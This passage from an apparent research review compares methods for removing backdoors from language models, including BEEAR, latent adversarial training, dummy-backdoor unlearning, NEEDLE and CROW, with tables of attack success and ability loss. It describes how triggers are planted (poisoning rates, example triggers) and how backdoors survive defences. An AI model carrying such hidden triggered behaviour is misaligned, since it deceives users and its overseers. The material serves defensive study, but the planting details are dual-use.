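| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Changing the activations worked far better than DPO alone. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. But the trigger still made every repaired model's answers less safe, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. These scores suggest that the backdoors were greatly weakened, although Sheshadri and colleagues describe them as removed.

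Experiments compared defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A defence that searched for harmful prompts took 6,558 times as much compute as ordinary training to refuse harmful requests. A defence that changed both the word representations and the later activations took nine times as much compute as ordinary training and was usually at least as effective as the search.

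Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, use one change for all prompts instead of a separate change for each. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that the trigger moved them in a fairly uniform direction. Their search therefore looks for a single shift $\delta$, applied to the last few tokens of every prompt, that makes harmful answers more likely and safe ones less likely:

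$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,y^{\text{harm}}_i\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,y^{\text{safe}}_i\big)\Big]$$

The harmful answer can be just the word "Sure" in reply to a harmful request. The developer then trains the model to answer safely under this shift and to keep its ordinary abilities on separate examples without it. The developer alternates the two steps until performance on held-out examples is stable.

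Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. BEEAR cut the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors planted through human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a model that imitated the code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. They reported no loss of helpfulness.

A later test of BEEAR was much less favourable. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with three kinds of trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. For a nonsense word, the trigger's success rate fell from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10, which makes the model nearly useless. For prompts rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, the success rate fell only from 93% to 59%. BEEAR did better on prompts with a set grammatical pattern, where the success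 rate fell from 78% to 16% and helpfulness fell by about half a point.

Iwahana and colleagues ran the official code but mostly did not tune the settings, and they were promoting a rival method. Sheshadri and colleagues found latent adversarial training hard to configure, because its results depend heavily on the choice of data, layers and budget. The poor results are still relevant, because a developer facing an unknown trigger can't use the attack success rate to choose these settings.

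CROW, another recent defence, combines small worst-case changes to the word representations with a penalty on differences between neighbouring layers. In the same tests by Iwahana and colleagues, it barely lowered the success rate of any of the three triggers.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A developer can plant a known trigger in a model and then train the model to ignore it, without having to find the attacker's trigger. Developers hope this will also weaken unknown backdoors, which may rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model. The method resembles training an image classifier against simulated poisons, except that the language model first learns the bad behaviour.

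Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested how far such removal spreads. They used six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families, with eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The behaviours came in four pairs:

- switching to French or German
- turning positive or negative in tone
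- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in capitals or lower case

They planted the backdoors by continuing the models' pretraining for 50 steps. Each step used 1,024 texts, and each backdoor appeared in 1% of them (about 500 in total). They then removed one backdoor at a time in 20 further steps, in which 1% of the texts (about 200 in total) contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. A control run used the same kind of text without any triggers.

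In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Training on clean text as a control had no effect on any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting did not cause the suppression.

The clearest failures were the fixed-sentence backdoors, "Bob" and "Alice". Removing other kinds of backdoor had little effect on them in all the models studied, and their success rates stayed near 100% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on broader or more robust mechanisms than a general behaviour such as changing language.

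To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how each removal changed the model's activations on prompts with a given trigger. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the rank correlation between the difference in these activation changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. However, a developer can't use this measurement to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires that backdoor's trigger.

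All eight triggers had the same form, so a model could have learned to ignore groups of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another whose trigger has a different form, but one pair is not enough to show how common this is.

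The removal stage hardly affected the models' abilities, but planting the backdoors sometimes reduced them more. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during the planting stage, then stayed between 69.5 and 69.9 after the removals. The control run also ended at 69.9, so the drop probably came from the extra pretraining on web text.

Iwahana and colleagues developed the same idea into a defence for people who receive a finished model:

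1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests containing a known dummy trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include 200 requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 requests with the dummy trigger, now paired with refusals.

Both stages use LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The unknown triggers were a nonsense word, Shakespearean style and a fixed grammatical pattern. An attack counted as successful if the model did not refuse a harmful request. Each percentage in the table is based on 99 requests. The first row is a control in which the researchers trained the model on refusals without planting a dummy.

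| Model and treatment | Nonsense word | Shakespearean style | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals only | 84% → 58% | 93% → 88% | 78% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dummy backdoor | 84% → 1% | 93% → 7% | 78% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dummy backdoor | 85% → 1% | 88% → 3% | 75% → 1% |
| Mistral-7B, dummy backdoor | 78% → 0% | 87% → 1% | 55% → 0% |

The control shows that refusal training explains much of the improvement for the grammatical pattern but very little for the Shakespearean style. Helpfulness rose slightly for Llama, changed little for Qwen and fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 10 for Mistral.

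The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters when the developer added the dummy examples to the poisoned fine-tuning data. The unknown triggers' success rates fell from 72–91% to at most 3%.

These results depend on the developer guessing the attacker's aim. When the dummy trigger made the model say "You are stupid" and the unknown trigger made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy cut the unknown trigger's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen. In Mistral, the rate rose from 83% to 84%. Dummy triggers that produce a fixed phrase, as this one does, may simply work poorly, which would agree with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing the "Bob" backdoor did little to the French one.

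A developer could plant several dummies with different behaviours, but Iwahana and colleagues warn that this might take more compute and harm the model. Neither group tested its method against an adaptive attacker, though both recognise that such an attacker could try to design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the dummies a developer is likely to plant.

### When the defender knows the trigger

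The problem is much easier, though not trivial, when the trigger is known. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) present NEEDLE, which edits the model's weights directly instead of training the model. They suggest finding the trigger with tools such as the one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). *The Trigger in the Haystack* also says that security researchers have not yet agreed on a practical and scalable defence.

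NEEDLE compares average activations with and without the trigger to find a direction $b$ that represents the backdoor. This direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so deleting it outright makes the model less safe. NEEDLE therefore also estimates four refusal directions, collected in a matrix $R$, and changes each weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I-RR^\top)\,b$$

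Here $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction that does not overlap with refusal. The edit stops the layer from writing anything along $b$ and leaves what it writes along the refusal directions unchanged.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with a refusal direction of (1, 0) and a backdoor direction of (0.6, 0.8). Then $u$ is (0, 0.8). A weight column of (2, 1) has a backdoor component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit subtracts (0, 0.8) × 2/0.64, or (0, 2.5), which leaves (2, −1.5). The backdoor component is now 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2. A further correction compensates for changes that build up across layers.

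Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. The table gives average attack success and the average loss of ability relative to the backdoored model.

| Defence | Must know the trigger | Attack success, Gemma 3 | Attack success, Qwen3 | Loss of ability, Gemma 3 | Loss of ability, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% | | |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | gain of 0.8% | gain of 2.0% |
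| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | gain of 1.6% | gain of 3.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in clean prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | gain of 0.7% | gain of 1.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

BD-VAX, which is related to the dummy-backdoor method, plants backdoors in copies of the model, uses the resulting weight changes to find suspicious components, and suppresses those components in the original.

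The simplest use of a known trigger is to insert it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer normally. This cut the success rates of four of the six backdoors to at most 1%, but the two that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, so the model probably learned to ignore the trigger there but not in requests for code. NEEDLE cut the success rates of these two backdoors to 0%, but it used coding prompts to find the direction for them, so the comparison favours it somewhat. If a backdoor can survive training on the wrong kind of prompt even when the trigger is known, training with a dummy trigger may have the same weakness.

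NEEDLE was least effective against a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests, because the method is designed to preserve refusal. One version of this backdoor still succeeded 15.5% of the time in Qwen3.

Training a classifier to avoid a backdoor's target answer can move the backdoor instead of removing it. If a trigger makes a news classifier answer "sports", training the model to avoid "sports" raises the probability of every other answer, so the trigger may start to produce "business". Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, instead train the model to give the same prediction, with similar activations, whether or not the trigger is present. They estimate the trigger from suspicious training examples.

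Their method came closest to a model retrained on clean data in 30 of 45 tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It was weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure. In the worst case, a Mistral model correctly classified 46.8% of news articles with the trigger, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

One defence faced an attacker who tried to evade it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in blanks. The method finds the trigger from its effect on the model's predictions, then uses it to guide further training on the model's own outputs. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Trying to hide the trigger's effect on the model's initial predictions reduced the backdoor's own success rate from 82% to 6%, although this test covered only one backdoor in one 8-billion-parameter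 model.

### Model size and stage of training

Almost all these experiments used backdoors planted after pretraining. The exceptions are the French and German backdoors in the Gaperon models, which the models' developers planted during pretraining.

| Defence | Largest language model | When the backdoor entered the model |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for bad prompts, Anthropic | Claude models from 2024 or earlier | Fine-tuning |
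| Pirate training | 70 billion | Fine-tuning |
| Latent adversarial training, Casper and colleagues | 7 billion | Fine-tuning |
| Latent adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues | 7 billion | Training on human feedback |
| BEEAR | 7 billion | Fine-tuning or training on human feedback |
| Removing one backdoor to suppress others, Bouger and colleagues | 8 billion | Continued pretraining, plus two from original pretraining |
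| Dummy backdoor | 32 billion | Fine-tuning |
| NEEDLE | 12 billion | Fine-tuning |

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had planted later, weakened both language backdoors. A developer might therefore be able to weaken a backdoor from pretraining by planting and removing another one afterwards, at least when the two happen to be similar inside the model.

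No published study has tested any of these defences on a model as large as today's frontier models. For the methods that fine-tune a finished model, the compute required is unlikely to be the reason. The dummy-backdoor method took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. If compute grows in proportion to model size, a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 50 times as much, or about seven and a half hours of processor time, though it would need many processors to fit in memory.

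Suitable test models are harder to get because researchers need access to the weights, and a realistic test of pretraining poison needs a large model that was poisoned during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues mention Apertus, another public model with backdoors planted during pretraining, which would allow a second test without the cost of a new pretraining run.
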